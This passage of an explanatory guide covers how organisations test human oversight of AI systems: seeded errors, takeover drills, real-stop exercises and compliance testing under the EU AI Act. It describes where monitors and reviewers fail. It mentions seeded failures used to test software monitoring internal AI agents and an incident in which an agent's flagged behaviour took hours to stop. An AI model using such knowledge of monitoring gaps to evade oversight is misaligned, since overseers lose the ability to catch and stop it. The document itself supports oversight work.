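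In that experiment, 22% of replies contained errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites much lower rates for AI-written clinical summaries, of which 1.47% contained invented information and 3.45% left something out. If the rare-target effect applies to reading, physicians might catch an even smaller share of errors at those rates.

Human checks can work much better when errors are frequent. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that clinicians' checks reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reviewer has to notice what isn't there.

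AI reviewers also seem prone to missing omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93 errors, and all seven they missed were omissions. An office should therefore test its reviewers, whether people or AI systems, by removing information from documents as well as inserting wrong information.

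In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a check, and sometimes passed the checks despite containing a defect. People readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Someone who clicks, scrolls and runs tests may therefore look attentive without examining the faulty code.

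A low human detection rate doesn't always mean that errors got through. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments at an X-ray research facility in which the human team member detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of AI agents. But the agents also corrected themselves and each other, so they may have fixed some errors before the person could catch them.

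AI companies rely on human reviewers too. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that companies have begun using seeded failures to test the software that monitors their internal agents, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the software flags. Anthropic ran an experiment with permission prompts, but its participants were paid outsiders. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the share of seeded failures that get past both the software and the people.

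### Seeding without doing harm

A seeded error can reach a customer if the reviewer misses it. In an approval design, the software can prevent this by keeping the correct version and restoring it after the reviewer decides, before anything takes effect. The organisation should first test the restoration with harmless changes, and should keep a register of seeded errors so that nobody later uses one to train the AI. If an error that got through could injure someone, as with a prescription, the organisation should use fictitious patients.

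Planting errors as a test is riskier when the system acts without approval. The hotel shouldn't put a real room on sale for £1.50 to see whether the clerk notices, but it can show her a simulated price feed if she can't tell it from the live one and someone else watches the real prices during the test.

People can also game the test. Handlers may warn each other about a seeded claim, and a manager whose bonus depends on the catch rate may choose easy errors. The person who selects the seeds should therefore have nothing to gain from the score, and each handler should get different ones. Pistillo and colleagues caution that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so even a programme that nobody games probably overstates how much people catch.

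Mitchell and colleagues propose that missing a seeded error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but they acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. An office can reduce this risk by telling staff that it seeds errors, though not when, and by agreeing in advance who sees individual results. It should use those results to decide on training rather than pay. Ten results a month per handler are also too few to rank people fairly.

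### Testing judgement, takeover time and authority

A handler may miss a seeded error because she wasn't paying attention or because she doesn't know enough to recognise it. To find out which, the office can give her claims with known answers and no AI output. It can also give her a wrong decision, tell her it is wrong, and ask her to find and correct the mistake. If she succeeds at these tests but still misses seeded errors in her daily work, she needs shorter sessions or fewer claims rather than insurance training. Some pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had the opposite difficulty. They noticed that an instrument was faulty but couldn't identify the fault.

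The 40 blind claims a day already provide plenty of unaided answers. A senior handler should mark a sample of these answers without knowing who gave them.

Drills should be unannounced and should run from the start of the failure until the person is doing the job correctly. It helps to time each stage separately. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Ending the run took another two and a half hours, so faster alarms would have made little difference.

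If the hotel drills each of its five clerks once a quarter, it has 20 results after a year. Even if all 20 takeovers are within the three-minute limit, as many as one in seven takeovers in general could still be too slow. The hotel should therefore hold some drills at night and in busy periods, when slow takeovers are most likely.

Testing should also include a drill in which many things go wrong at once. Pistillo and colleagues note that people at Anthropic review about 50 flagged agent records a week. At that pace, reviewing 5,000 flagged records from one incident would take almost two years, although reviewers would presumably speed up in an emergency.

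A real stop tests whether anyone would dare to press the button, while pressing it on a test system shows only that the button works. One method for checking human oversight in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) is to confirm that an operator can take control at any time during operation. For the hotel, that includes a Friday evening when the manager is out.

The hotel could show the clerk a warning that meets its written rule for freezing prices, and let her freeze the live system. The owner then checks whether she asked for permission first, whether the travel sites also stopped selling, and how her manager reacted. A needless freeze costs £100, so two exercises a year cost £200. The owner should tell her afterwards that it was an exercise, and tell her manager only after he has reacted. An organisation whose system can't stop safely has to fix that before running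 such an exercise.

The table gives a starting schedule for the claims office. No study has established these intervals or pass marks, so the office should adjust them based on how much harm a failure could cause.

| Test | Who runs it | How often | Retrain people if | Change the design if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | A quality team that doesn't manage the handlers | Ten per handler each month | One handler keeps missing errors that colleagues catch | The team stays below 80% after retraining |
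| Unaided cases | A senior handler, marking without names | Every two months | Someone falls below the standard for a new handler working alone | Most handlers fail on the same type of claim |
| Unannounced drill | The operations manager | Every quarter, on different shifts | Someone doesn't know the steps | The slowest takeovers exceed the time before harm |
| Real stop | A director outside the claims department | Twice a year | Someone doesn't know they may stop the system | Someone waits for permission, or a manager penalises them for stopping |

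The office should repeat the relevant tests after a major update to the AI or a large change of staff. A team that fails to notice problems may need shorter shifts, fewer claims per person or a second automatic check. If takeovers are too slow, the office needs a safe fallback that doesn't wait for a person.

### Tests as evidence of compliance

An organisation subject to Article 14 of the AI Act may also have to demonstrate that its oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to do this. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has been trained. Or researchers could observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

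A checklist is quick, but the window company could tick every box and still have an estimator who, because the sales manager is waiting, approves a quote she knows is wrong. Observation would reveal more, but Langer and colleagues point out that it requires expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, that the results may not apply elsewhere, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat it. Some goals, such as fairness, have several incompatible definitions, so an auditor may have no agreed definition to test against.

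They suggest combining the two, for instance by starting with a checklist and adding observation if the results are unclear. But a checklist can produce a clear result that is wrong. A modest programme of seeded errors is cheap enough to run from the start. At £20 an hour, the claims office's 12 hours of reviewing cost £240 a month, plus the time to prepare the seeded errors. A small company could test less often and pool several months of results.

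Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an organisation justifies it afterwards. The claims office can guard against this by writing down its pass marks, and what it will do if it fails them, before it plants the first error.
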